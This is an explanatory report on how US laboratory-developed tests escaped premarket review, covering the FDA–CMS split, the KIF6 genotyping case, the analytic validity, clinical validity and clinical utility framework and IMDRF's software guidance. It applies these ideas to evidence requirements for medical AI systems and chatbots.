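# Proof before sale: what the fight over laboratory-developed tests shows about evidence requirements for AI systems

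## What laboratory-developed tests are and why AI policy looks to them

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and runs on patients' samples. For decades American laboratories could sell such tests after checking that they measured accurately, without showing a federal regulator that doctors could learn anything reliable about a patient from the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, maintained that it could demand that proof but mostly chose not to. When it tried, a court ruled against it in March 2025. The history interests people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems, especially medical ones, similarly go on sale when the developer has good results on test data but much less evidence about the people customers will use the system on.

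The alternative to an LDT is a test kit, which a manufacturer sells to many laboratories and the FDA regulates as a medical device. Often the two measure the same thing. The FDA's page *Laboratory Developed Tests* gives vitamin D as an example. A hospital laboratory may run its own vitamin D assay (a procedure for measuring how much of a substance a sample contains) even though an FDA-cleared one is on the market. FDA staff wrote a review summary for one such kit, made by Diazyme. It describes the kit's chemistry, in which vitamin D raises the activity of an enzyme and an analyser measures that activity by how much light the sample absorbs. It also covers the manufacturer's performance studies, including a precision study on 11 samples. A hospital's own assay might use the same chemistry, or better chemistry, and give the patient the same kind of number, but no FDA reviewer would have looked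 at the hospital's data.

Any change that a laboratory makes to an FDA-reviewed test, even to how staff handle the specimens, turns it into an LDT. *The Role of Lab-Developed Tests in the In Vitro Diagnostics Market* (2021), from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit research organisation, reports a survey answered by 195 laboratory managers, some of whom did not know this. Managers said they use LDTs when no reviewed test exists or when the existing one does not suit their patients, and sometimes to save money or time. Nobody keeps a complete list of LDTs. Pew's *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?* gives an FDA estimate that 650 laboratories develop their own tests, while the laboratories' trade association said that most of the 11,633 permitted to do so did.

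### The two regulators

The FDA's authority comes from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which brought devices for human use under a single system of regulation. A product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" counts as a device, so the FDA regulates test kits, and it long held that this definition also covered LDTs. A kit manufacturer must register with the agency, list its products, report harms and follow rules on labelling and manufacturing quality. Unless the kit is low-risk, the manufacturer must also submit evidence before the first sale. The FDA can recall a faulty kit.

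The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large federal health insurance programmes, certifies laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). *Patient safety and healthcare quality of U.S. laboratory developed tests* (Kurnat-Thoma, 2024) traces the law to a 1987 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that poorly trained and unsupervised staff were misreading Pap smears, the screening test for cervical cancer. CLIA accordingly sets standards for staff, quality control and record-keeping, and inspectors visit every two years. About 330,000 laboratories now hold certificates.

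CLIA does set some requirements for the tests themselves. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), a laboratory that uses an unmodified FDA-reviewed kit must verify that the kit performs as it should, while a laboratory that builds or modifies a test must establish its performance from scratch. The second laboratory must measure how close the readings are to the true value, how much they vary between runs, how small an amount the test can detect and whether other substances in the sample interfere. It must also determine the range over which it can report results and the range that counts as normal. These requirements all concern the measurement. CLIA leaves clinical validity, meaning whether the number identifies a disease, to the laboratory.

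According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests* (2014), the FDA regulates the test and the quality of its design and manufacture, while CMS regulates the laboratory and the testing process. Senior officials of both agencies defended that split in January 2024, when the FDA was preparing to extend its reviews to LDTs. Shuren and Hughes (2024) wrote in *FDA and CMS Statement* that CMS "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work". They were arguing for the FDA's plan, but the remark is hard to dismiss as an attempt to gain authority because CMS was also admitting its own limits.

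### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much harm a failure could do, which for a diagnostic test means the harm from a wrong result. Pew's examples are a cholesterol test (Class I, the lowest risk), a pregnancy test (Class II), and a genetic test that doctors use to choose a cancer therapy (Class III). Most Class I tests and some Class II tests don't need premarket review, in which the FDA examines evidence before a test is sold. The rest of Class II and all of Class III need this review, which has three routes.

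Most devices the FDA reviews go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, as Diazyme did with its vitamin D kit. The evidence is largely comparative, so a new kit can rely on what the FDA already accepted about an older one. The standard of proof is lower than for premarket approval, and if the evidence for the older product was weak, showing equivalence does not make it stronger.

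De Novo classification is for a new kind of device that has no equivalent on the market but poses only low or moderate risk. Such a device would otherwise land in Class III simply for being new. The manufacturer asks the FDA to place it in Class I or II, and the agency can attach conditions that later products of the same type must also meet. Those products can then use 510(k). The conditions can be very specific. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces a file for a vitamin D test whose manufacturer had to check accuracy on at least 115 blood samples spanning the test's range, against a reference method or a more exacting type of legally marketed assay. The manufacturer also measured how much readings varied across three sites and five days.

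Premarket approval is the strictest route. It applies mainly to Class III devices, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the product itself is safe and effective, without relying on its similarity to an older product. For a test that guides cancer treatment, that normally means studies in patients. The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one under premarket approval, though advertising tends to blur the difference.

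### What a laboratory could skip

Suppose a laboratory thinks that a certain protein in the blood is a sign of early pancreatic cancer. It builds an assay for the protein. It checks that repeated runs agree, that known concentrations come out right and that other proteins do not confuse the reading. Once those bench checks are done and on file, CLIA allows it to report results to patients, and it can begin selling the test. Nobody outside the laboratory has asked how many people with a high reading actually have the cancer. An inspector may not arrive for up to two years, and will then look at the bench records. If false alarms send healthy people for surgery in the meantime, the laboratory has no duty to report it, and CMS has no power to recall the test. A manufacturer that wanted to sell the same assay as a kit would have had to put evidence about patients in front of the FDA first. (New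 York State, which reviews many LDTs itself, is a partial exception.)

A test can be good without outside review. Pew grants that some LDTs perform as well as reviewed tests or better, particularly in sophisticated laboratories, and many laboratories do study whether their results mean what they are supposed to mean. ARUP Laboratories, a large laboratory in Utah, tells customers when the FDA has not cleared or approved a test. Its standard wording for one group of tests adds that the FDA has decided "such clearance or approval is not necessary". A doctor can learn from this wording who checked the test, but not what the checks covered.

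Even the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), a professional body that opposes FDA review and sued the agency, asked CMS in September 2026 to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every test they develop. Acceptable evidence would include clinical trials, published literature and individual case histories. A laboratory could meet this requirement with a few case histories, on its own judgment, which is much less demanding than an FDA review. Most of the disagreement is now over how much evidence to require and who should judge it.

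As of December 2026, LDTs remain under CLIA alone, because a federal court struck down the FDA's 2024 rule and the agency declined to appeal, as AABB reported in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). Reform efforts have moved to CLIA. Over the summer, CMS collected comments on its rules, which have changed little since 1992. It asked whether some testing methods need checks that the rules do not yet cover, possibly including clinical validity. In Congress, the Enhancing CLIA Act would write into law that LDTs are not devices while requiring them to be analytically and clinically valid, according to the law firm Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026). Its prospects look poor. The health policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) noted that the bill was introduced without cosponsors or a Senate version, and that its author retires at the end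 of the year.

Because this system leaves so much to the laboratory, it depends heavily on who runs the laboratory. In October 2026, CMS proposed to stop requiring board certification for doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories, the kind allowed to develop LDTs. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine strongly opposes the change (ADLM, 2026).

### Why writers on AI use the comparison

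The comparison is partly literal, because laboratory tests already use AI. The FDA cited the growing reliance on software as one reason for its 2024 rule in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024). The rule would have exempted most existing tests from premarket review, but a laboratory that added machine learning to a test's algorithm could have lost that exemption, according to the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, a set of answers to common questions. In 2026, CMS asked laboratories how they check the AI tools that help interpret results. It also asked about companies that handle no samples and only interpret data from other laboratories. CMS guidance has so far left these companies outside CLIA. In a September statement, ADLM (2026) answered that AI tools should meet the same validation and monitoring standards as any other laboratory test.

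Laboratory-developed tests and some AI systems are built in similar ways. Laboratories develop and revise their tests quickly, and the developer is often also the user. The Association for Molecular Pathology counts this among the strengths of the current system, since a laboratory can modify a test as soon as medical knowledge changes. Similarly, a hospital's data team may train a model on the hospital's own records to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight, then retrain it when its predictions become less accurate. Full FDA review of every revision would be a heavy burden on both laboratories and hospitals. But frequent revision is also a reason to require new evidence, since evidence about last year's version may not hold for this year's.

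Both products can also do well in the laboratory before anyone has shown that they work on patients. Pew points out that a CLIA check covers only the conditions and patients of the laboratory concerned, and its findings do not carry over to other places. Similarly, a model's score for detecting pneumonia on one hospital's archived X-rays does not show how well it will work with another hospital's scanners and patients, or whether its alerts will change what doctors do. Kurnat-Thoma, writing about genetic tests, expects difficulty if hospitals adopt AI widely before they have the clinical research, laboratory quality management and harm reporting to support it. Other scholars go further and propose copying parts of laboratory regulation for AI.

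The FDA left LDTs alone when most were simple tests that a laboratory ran in small numbers for local patients, and it kept doing so as companies began to sell complex LDTs nationwide. Pew argues that this gave developers a reason to sell a test as an LDT and avoid the cost of proving that it works. An AI exemption that depends on who built the system, or on what the supplier calls it, could have the same effect.

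Any rule borrowed from laboratory tests would have to deal with AI systems that may each serve many purposes and millions of users. A vitamin D assay has one purpose, so a reviewer can ask for proof that it works for that purpose in the patients the laboratory offers it to. A general-purpose chatbot may summarise a medical record for one user and explain a rash to the next, and no single study could cover everything people do with it. Scale alone is a weaker distinction, since Pew found that LDTs can now reach millions of people as well.

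The supplier can also change an AI system remotely. When a laboratory alters an assay, it makes the change itself, and CLIA requires it to establish the performance of the altered test. A hospital that uses a supplier's model over the internet may have tested it carefully in March and be running a different model in June, perhaps without knowing. CLIA holds laboratories responsible for tests they control. The hospital controls much less, so certifying it would not be enough unless the supplier also had to give notice of changes and evidence about them.

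## Analytic validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

The laboratory with the pancreatic cancer assay could measure a protein without knowing how many people with a high reading had cancer, or whether finding them early would help them. Evaluators of diagnostic tests consider these three questions separately. Analytic validity is how accurately and repeatably a test measures its target. Clinical validity is how well the result identifies or predicts a patient's condition in the population where doctors will use the test. Clinical utility is whether using the result leaves patients better off. A test can do well on one and badly on another, so a developer needs separate evidence for each.

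### Origin in genetic testing

Genetic tests made the difference between these three properties hard to ignore. A laboratory may read a stretch of DNA almost without error even if that DNA is only weakly linked to a disease, or if nobody can treat the disease. In a 1997 report on the website of NHGRI, the US genome research institute, a federal task force held that clinical use of a genetic test requires evidence that the gene is associated with the disease, that the test has analytical and clinical validity, and that the results are useful to the people tested.

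The Foundation for Blood Research then developed a procedure for reviewing such evidence under an agreement with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as Palomaki, McClain and Haddow explain in *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (2005). ACCE stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and the ethical, legal and social implications of testing, such as stigma and loss of privacy. James Haddow's team set out 44 questions for reviewers in *Introduction to ACCE*. The first seven cover which disorder the test concerns, in what setting doctors will use it, and whether it stands alone or belongs to a series, rather than how well it performs. The first ACCE review covered cystic fibrosis testing in pregnancy. Testing a child with repeated lung infections for the same mutations would be a different setting and would need its own evidence, because such a child is far more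 likely to have the disease.

The 44 ACCE questions have no pass marks, so a regulator who adopts them still has to decide how good the answers must be. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) describes a comparison of four evaluation methods, of which only two were designed for making decisions, and ACCE was not one of those two.

### What each one is measured by

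For a test that reports a quantity, analytic validity comes down mainly to three of the bench measurements that CLIA requires: accuracy, precision and the detection limit (the smallest amount that the assay can detect). Laboratories often express accuracy as bias, the average reading minus the true value, and precision as the coefficient of variation:

- Coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean × 100%

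Suppose a sample contains 50 units of a substance and repeated runs average 52, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The bias is 2 units and the coefficient of variation is 5%.

A genetic test usually gives a yes or a no, so its analytic validity is measured by sensitivity and specificity. Analytic sensitivity is the share of samples with the mutation that the test reports as positive, and analytic specificity is the share of samples without the mutation that it reports as negative. ACCE reviewers also ask how often the test gives no usable result, what range of specimens the laboratory tried, and whether other laboratories get the same results. Laboratories can check all of this without knowing whether the people who supplied the samples were ill.

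Clinical validity requires that knowledge. The evaluator takes a group of people, finds out by some better method who has the disease, and compares that with the test results. Sick people who test positive are true positives (TP) and sick people who test negative are false negatives (FN). Healthy people are either true negatives (TN) or false positives (FP). Four ratios follow:

- Sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of sick people whom the test catches
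- Specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP), the share of healthy people whom it clears
- Positive predictive value = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of positive results that are right
- Negative predictive value = TN ÷ (TN + FN), the share of negative results that are right

The word "sensitivity" causes confusion because it is used for both analytic and clinical validity, with different denominators. A test that finds every copy of the one mutation it looks for has perfect analytic sensitivity, but its clinical sensitivity is poor if it misses most patients because their disease comes from other mutations.

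The measure of clinical utility is what happens to patients. The most convincing evidence is a trial that randomly assigns some patients to care with the test and others to care without it, then counts deaths, heart attacks or whatever the test should help to prevent. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a new test tend to differ from those who don't, for instance in income or in general health. The usual summaries are:

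- Absolute risk reduction = event rate without the test − event rate with it
- Number needed to test = 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction

If 5% of untested patients die and 4% of tested ones do, testing lowers the death rate by one percentage point, and doctors must test 100 people to prevent one death. A test can have excellent clinical validity and still not reduce deaths. ACCE reviewers therefore ask whether an effective remedy exists and whether patients can get it, and they weigh the harms of follow-up procedures against the benefits.

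### The same test in two populations

The table shows the results if 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both when 10% of them have the disease and when 1% do.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives (90% of the sick) | 900 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives (5% of the healthy) | 450 | 495 |
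| All positive results | 1,350 | 585 |
| Positive predictive value | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The laboratory has not touched the instrument. In the first population, a doctor who sees a positive result has probably found a sick patient. In the second, the patient is probably healthy, and more than five out of six people with positive results will go through the worry and the follow-up for nothing. The general formula, with every quantity written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

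- Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The calculation is quicker with odds. Dividing sensitivity by (1 − specificity) gives the positive likelihood ratio, here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by that number. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 18:9, or 2:1. At 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 18:99, or 2:11. A positive result from this test is more likely right than wrong only where prevalence exceeds 1 in 19, about 5.3%.

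When a disease is rare, raising a test's sensitivity does little to improve its positive predictive value. In the second population, raising sensitivity to 100% lifts that value only to 16.8%, while raising specificity to 99% instead lifts it to 47.6%. If a second test performs as well as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, about 77% of people who test positive on both will have the disease. Repeating the same test may help much less, since whatever caused the first false positive may cause another.

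The laboratories' side of the LDT dispute accepts this arithmetic. *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015), the Association for Molecular Pathology's rebuttal of the FDA's case for regulating LDTs, points out that trisomy 13 and trisomy 18, two serious chromosome disorders, are so rare that prenatal screening for them has a lower positive predictive value, whether or not the FDA has approved the test. Nobody can therefore judge such a test without knowing who will take it.

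### KIF6: a readable gene and a failed prediction

In 2007 researchers identified a variant of the KIF6 gene as a possible risk factor for coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Later studies suggested that carriers also benefited more than other patients from statins, widely prescribed drugs that lower cholesterol. Berkeley HeartLab, a Californian laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Celera, sold StatinCheck, a genotyping test for the variant. Patients with one or two copies of the variant tested positive.

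*KIF6 p.Trp719Arg Testing to Assess Risk of Coronary Artery Disease* (Allingham-Hawkins, Lea and Levine, 2010) assessed the test under the first three ACCE headings. The evidence that laboratories could detect the variant was limited but good. One study reported an analytic sensitivity of 97.9%, although Berkeley HeartLab had not published enough detail to show that it used the same method. The serious doubts were about the variant's clinical significance.

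Five studies, all by people associated with Celera, supported the claims. They reported hazard ratios, which divide the rate of heart problems among carriers by the rate among noncarriers. The ratio was 1.18 in one large study of women and 1.57 in a trial of patients with earlier heart attacks. In a trial of elderly people, it was 1.27 for those with existing vascular disease and 0.83 for those without, and neither was statistically distinguishable from 1. The results for statins looked much stronger. In a Scottish trial, pravastatin cut carriers' absolute risk by 5.49 percentage points and noncarriers' by 0.09, so doctors would have to treat about 18 carriers to prevent one event, against about 1,100 noncarriers. If those figures were right, a doctor could reasonably decide not to prescribe the drug to noncarriers, but if they were wrong, doctors relying on the test would withhold a treatment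 that works.

Allingham-Hawkins and her colleagues found several reasons for caution. All the studies were retrospective, using data from earlier trials. Carriers of two copies did not differ significantly from noncarriers in any of the association studies, and in several cases a significant difference appeared only after the researchers pooled carriers of two copies with carriers of one. Small numbers could explain that, but two copies of a variant that causes disease would normally do at least as much harm as one. An outside group had also found no link with coronary disease in two other collections of patients, using a better-established variant to check that its method could detect a real link. On clinical utility, the reviewers found no studies of health outcomes. One study in progress, with Celera's collaboration, was testing whether people who learned their KIF6 status would take their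 statins more faithfully.

Larger studies did not support the test. Assimes, Holm and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of Association Between the Trp719Arg Polymorphism in Kinesin-Like Protein-6*, combined 19 studies with 17,000 patients and 39,369 controls and found no association between the variant and coronary disease. Hopewell and colleagues (2011) reported *No impact of KIF6 genotype on vascular risk and statin response* among 18,348 participants in a British trial that had randomly assigned people to simvastatin or a placebo for five years.

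According to Celera (2011), the FDA told the company on April 7, 2011 that it could not approve the KIF6 test kit without major changes to the application. The agency considered the clinical data insufficient and suggested more evidence on clinical utility, possibly from a prospective randomised trial. Celera replied that differences in study design could explain the conflicting results. Some of its points were fair. Researchers had stopped one of the new trials early, which left only an 18% chance of detecting a link between the variant and heart disease if there was one. Celera also noted that a third of the placebo group in the British trial were taking statins by the end. But this statin use would make simvastatin look less effective than it was, and noncarriers on simvastatin still had significantly fewer cardiovascular events. Celera conceded that the extra benefit for carriers might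 not apply to every statin.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2012), in *Meta-Analyses of KIF6 Trp719Arg in Coronary Heart Disease and Statin Therapeutic Effect*, still found a hazard ratio of 1.27 for carriers when they pooled eight prospective studies, although seven case-control studies showed no association. If that estimate is right, then in a group where 10% of people develop heart disease and 55% carry the variant, about 11% of carriers and 9% of noncarriers would develop the disease. As a test for future heart disease, the genotype would have a sensitivity of roughly 61% and a specificity of roughly 46%, barely better than chance. Peng and colleagues also found that statins helped only carriers, but that is hard to reconcile with the British trial and is a weak basis for telling half of all patients that a statin will do little for them.

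Celera needed the FDA's approval to sell a kit, but Berkeley HeartLab had not needed it to sell the genotyping as a laboratory service. Hopewell and colleagues noted that doctors were already using the variant to guide statin treatment. The Association for Molecular Pathology contested many of the FDA's examples of faulty tests but did not defend this one. It replied only that outside experts working under a modernised CLIA could have assessed the test's clinical validity.

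### The regulators' version for software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, adapted this way of thinking to medical software. The document, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), often goes by its number, N41. It covers software with a medical purpose of its own and divides the evidence into three parts:

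- Valid clinical association: whether the kind of output the software produces has an established link to the condition it targets.
- Analytical validation: whether the software processes its input correctly and generates accurate, reliable and precise output.
- Clinical validation: whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care.

N41 differs from ACCE mainly in separating the science behind a product from the product itself. Doctors already accept the link between blood flow and stroke, so the developer of a program that diagnoses stroke by measuring blood flow can cite guidelines and published studies. Another example from N41 is a program that uses mood, pollen counts, gait and blood pressure to predict that someone's health is about to decline. Its developer must first establish that these measurements are linked to such a decline.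 KIF6 lacked a valid clinical association, and a better assay could not have supplied one.

N41 separates clinical validity from benefit to patients less clearly. Its measures for clinical validation include sensitivity and predictive values as well as the number needed to treat and ease of use. It defines a "clinically meaningful" output by its positive impact on health, but counts a diagnosis or a prediction of risk as an outcome. Developers may also cite existing studies, including studies of a different use if they can justify the comparison. A company could therefore call its software clinically validated based on sensitivity and specificity, without showing that any patient did better. ACCE's separate terms for clinical validity and clinical utility make that gap easier to see.

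The regulators also considered who should check the evidence. They sorted software into four categories according to how serious the condition is and how much the output determines care. Independent review matters most for software that diagnoses or treats serious or critical conditions, or that drives decisions in critical ones. For some low-risk software, the developer may check its own evidence. Besides regulators, independent reviewers can include outside experts, the editors of a scientific journal, and company staff who had no significant part in the development and no conflict of interest.

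N41 was never binding. The FDA published its own version as guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, connected the withdrawal with a wider relaxation of the agency's rules for digital health. The European Commission's guidance on medical software still draws on N41, and a draft on diagnostic tests from IMDRF (2026) keeps the division into scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance and includes a part on software.

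### Where a benchmark score falls

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 chest X-rays from one hospital's archive, trains a model on 90,000 of them and tests it on the other 10,000. The model agrees with the archive's labels on 95% of the test images. That 95% is its held-out accuracy. A benchmark score is the same kind of number, measured on a set of cases that many developers share. Both belong under analytical validation because they measure how well the software performs a technical task on test data.

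People easily mistake such figures for clinical validity because developers use the same formulas for sensitivity and specificity whether the cases come from an archive or a clinic. A study is evidence of clinical validity if its cases resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the model and each label records what was actually wrong with the patient. An archive seldom meets both conditions.

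Three FDA statisticians, Chen, Lu and Simonetti, warn in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) that randomly splitting one database makes the test data resemble the training data "too well", because both parts come from the same scanners and the same sort of patients. They recommend external validation on patients from other places, preferably several. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical imaging, confirmed independent external validation in only 24.5% of 705 studies.

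The mix of cases, which statisticians call the spectrum, can make test results misleading even when the data come from many hospitals. An archive of advanced tumours and perfectly healthy lungs makes the task easy, while a clinic sees small tumours and old scars that look like tumours. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to collect every case within the intended use that arrives over a set period, such as a year, including the awkward ones. It also warns that a good average may hide subgroups in which performance is more than 20% worse. A model can learn the wrong thing, such as recognising the scanner that a cancer ward uses instead of the cancer.

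The product itself can also exclude difficult cases. Many systems first run a quality check and reject images that are too blurred to read. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these may be difficult cases, so a stricter check can make the same model look better. If the software flags 80 of 100 patients with skin cancer, misses 10 and rejects the images of the other 10, a developer who leaves out the rejections will report a sensitivity of 89%. Counting them as failures gives 80%, which is closer to what matters to the patients.

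The labels themselves may be wrong, because for many tasks the "right answer" in a dataset is one doctor's reading of the image. Homeyer and colleagues cite many studies in which pathologists disagreed with each other and with their own earlier readings. They recommend using several annotators from different institutions and recording any disagreement that remains. A model that matches one radiologist 95% of the time has learned to reproduce that radiologist's readings, including the mistakes. Finding out whether the patient had pneumonia requires stronger evidence, such as a laboratory culture or follow-up.

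Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is useful for comparing models, but a hospital's results depend on the threshold it uses. If a higher threshold changed the earlier test's sensitivity from 90% to 70% and its specificity from 95% to 99%, then among 10,000 people with 1% prevalence, false alarms would fall from 495 to 99, while missed patients would rise from 10 to 30. Which threshold is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake does and on how many alarms the staff can handle, and the test data include neither.

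Low prevalence makes positive results less reliable for AI systems, just as it does for blood tests, and accuracy figures barely reflect this. The test in the table is right about 94.5% of the time at 10% prevalence and 95% of the time at 1%, so its accuracy rises slightly even though a positive result is much less likely to be correct. A program that always answered "healthy" would be 99% accurate in the second population and detect no cases. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem with predicted probabilities. Developers often train on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases, and a model trained that way may give a patient a 90% chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the odds need rescaling to 9 to 99, which is about 8%. The correction is simple arithmetic, but someone has to know the local prevalence and apply it.

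Many medical AI systems advise a doctor, so their effect on patients also depends on what the doctor does with the advice. Staff who have seen a dozen false alarms may dismiss a true one, and a tired radiologist may accept a wrong answer. The usual way to study this is a reader study, in which doctors assess cases with and without the software. That is better evidence than a score for the software alone. But the doctors are not making decisions about live patients, and nobody follows up what happened to the people in the images, so only a study in practice can establish clinical utility.

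### What a chatbot does to the scheme

The regulators wrote N41 for software that takes specified data and produces a specified kind of output for a stated purpose. A chatbot that answers any health question in free text has no fixed output and often no stated medical purpose. The scheme still helps show what is missing, but each part is harder to define for such a chatbot.

Valid clinical association assumes one output and one condition. A chatbot's reply to someone with a headache may include a list of causes, a suggestion about painkillers and a recommendation to see a doctor within a week. An evaluator could check each statement against the medical literature, but every statement could be well founded in general while the advice as a whole was wrong for a person who had mentioned taking blood thinners.

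Analytical validation needs a correct output for comparison, but many different answers from a medical chatbot may be acceptable. Developers can have doctors write a marking scheme for each question, but then the score depends partly on which doctors they asked. When the same question produces different answers, an evaluator measuring precision must distinguish changes in advice, which matter a great deal, from changes in wording, which hardly matter. The closest equivalent to a detection limit may be how faint a clue the chatbot can pick up, such as a single mention of chest tightness in a long message about stress at work. Medical examination questions test little of this ability because their writers have already picked out the relevant facts.

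Clinical validity can be defined for a chatbot only once its task is narrowed, for example to advising users with chest pain. Sensitivity could then be the share of users having a heart attack whom the chatbot tells to seek emergency care, and specificity the share of other users with chest pain whom it doesn't send there. To calculate either, the developer would have to know which users had heart attacks, and it normally never learns what happened after the conversation. Prevalence is equally hard to establish, because people who type their symptoms at home are not the people who arrive at a hospital. The user also does the job of the nurse who takes the blood sample for a laboratory test, and two people with the same condition may describe it so differently that the chatbot is in effect working from different specimens.

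Clinical utility is easier to define. Researchers could randomly assign people to have access to the chatbot or not, then count emergency visits, late diagnoses and deaths, without classifying any of its answers. But they would have to choose what the comparison group uses, since a chatbot may be better than a search engine and worse than a nurse on the telephone. Serious outcomes are rare, so the trial would need to be large or long, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended. A good average result could also hide harm to a minority, such as people who describe their symptoms badly.

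When the evidence does not support the claim, N41 suggests changing the software or narrowing its intended use to fit the evidence. A developer could test a chatbot on chest pain in adults who write in English and offer it for that use alone. But the chatbot would still answer questions about a baby's fever unless the developer blocked them.

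## How enforcement discretion let tests reach patients without clinical validation

The FDA would not approve Celera's KIF6 test kit, but Celera could still sell the test as a laboratory service because the agency did not enforce the device rules against most laboratories. Lawyers call such a choice enforcement discretion. For almost fifty years, this policy kept most LDTs out of premarket review, and the other checks on laboratories only partly made up for the missing review.

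### What enforcement discretion means in law

No agency can pursue every violation, so American law leaves agencies wide freedom to choose their targets. The leading case, Heckler v. Chaney (1985), also involved the FDA. Death row prisoners had asked the agency to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which it had never approved them, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume that they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency can weigh its budget, priorities and chances of success better than a court can, and that an agency generally doesn't coerce anyone by declining to act.

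Congress can override the presumption by specifying in a statute when an agency must act. The Court also left open what judges should do if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland intervened after health groups challenged the FDA's decision to postpone its review of e-cigarettes for years, but nobody won a similar ruling about LDTs.

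A patient who got a wrong result, or a kit maker competing with an exempt laboratory, had little chance of forcing the FDA in court to act. Laboratories could sue as soon as the agency tried to enforce the rules, and in 2024 their associations did. As a result, judges reviewed the attempt to end the exemption but not the decades in which it grew.

### How the exemption began

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 do not mention an exception for laboratories, and the FDA never issued a rule creating one. In its 2024 rule, the FDA said that enforcement discretion for LDTs "developed as a matter of practice".

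The FDA was slow to state publicly that the law applied to laboratories. In 1992, a draft guide on research-only products mentioned in passing that "home brew" tests had to meet the device requirements. The agency took a firmer position in 1997, 21 years after the law passed, when it described laboratories that develop their own tests as manufacturers of medical devices in a rule on test ingredients. It also said it was holding back because in-house tests had improved medical care and heavy regulation might do harm.

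The FDA explained the policy more fully in its proposal to end it, published in the Federal Register (2023). The LDTs of 1976 were few and local, and they were mainly for rare diseases or closely resembled standard tests. Skilled staff did the work by hand, using ingredients that were legally on sale for clinical use. The doctors who interpreted the results worked in the institution treating the patient, so they could notice when a result did not fit the patient and ask the laboratory to repeat it.

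This account is plausible, but the FDA wrote it 47 years later, in a document arguing that those conditions had disappeared. Opponents take the early silence to mean that nobody in 1976 thought of laboratories as device manufacturers. The court that ruled against the FDA in 2025 agreed with them that LDTs are services. If that is right, the FDA had no authority to regulate LDTs as devices during the decades when it was exercising enforcement discretion.

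*The changing regulatory landscape for laboratory developed tests* (Robinson, Carter and Brindley, 2021) lists three conditions for enforcement discretion: a single laboratory had to develop and run the test, an independent doctor had to order it, and the laboratory needed a CLIA certificate for high-complexity testing. The FDA sent warning letters to companies that moved a test from one laboratory to another or sold it directly to consumers. In 2019 it warned Inova Genomics Laboratory, which had called its genetic tests for drug response "exempt", that discretion did not exempt them and that the agency could enforce the rules when it saw fit. None of the three conditions limited how many patients could take a test or how serious the resulting decisions could be.

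### A new test inside a CLIA laboratory

The laboratory with the pancreatic cancer assay would start with section 493.1253 of the CLIA rules, part of the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the government's online edition. Before reporting any patient's result, it must establish six properties of the test. With invented figures, the work might go like this:

- **Accuracy:** Staff run samples that contain a known 100 units of the protein, and the readings average 103.
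- **Precision:** They run the same sample many times over several days and find that the readings vary by about 5%.
- **Analytic sensitivity:** They dilute samples until the assay can no longer distinguish the protein from nothing, which happens at 3 units.
- **Analytic specificity:** They add fats, haemoglobin and similar proteins to see whether these disturb the reading.
- **Reportable range:** They confirm that readings are dependable between 5 and 500 units.
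- **Reference interval:** They test 120 people whom they presume to be healthy, and 95% of the readings fall between 10 and 37 units.

The list ends with any other characteristic "required for test performance". That phrase could cover clinical validity, but CMS has not applied it that way.

The section does not specify a number of samples or a level of accuracy, so the laboratory judges what is good enough, and its director signs the procedure. It also exempts any test the laboratory was using before April 24, 2003. The wording is the same as in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015). A federal advisory committee, CLIAC (2024), recommended adding definitions of accuracy, precision, analytic sensitivity and specificity. The Department of Health and Human Services dissolved the committee in 2025.

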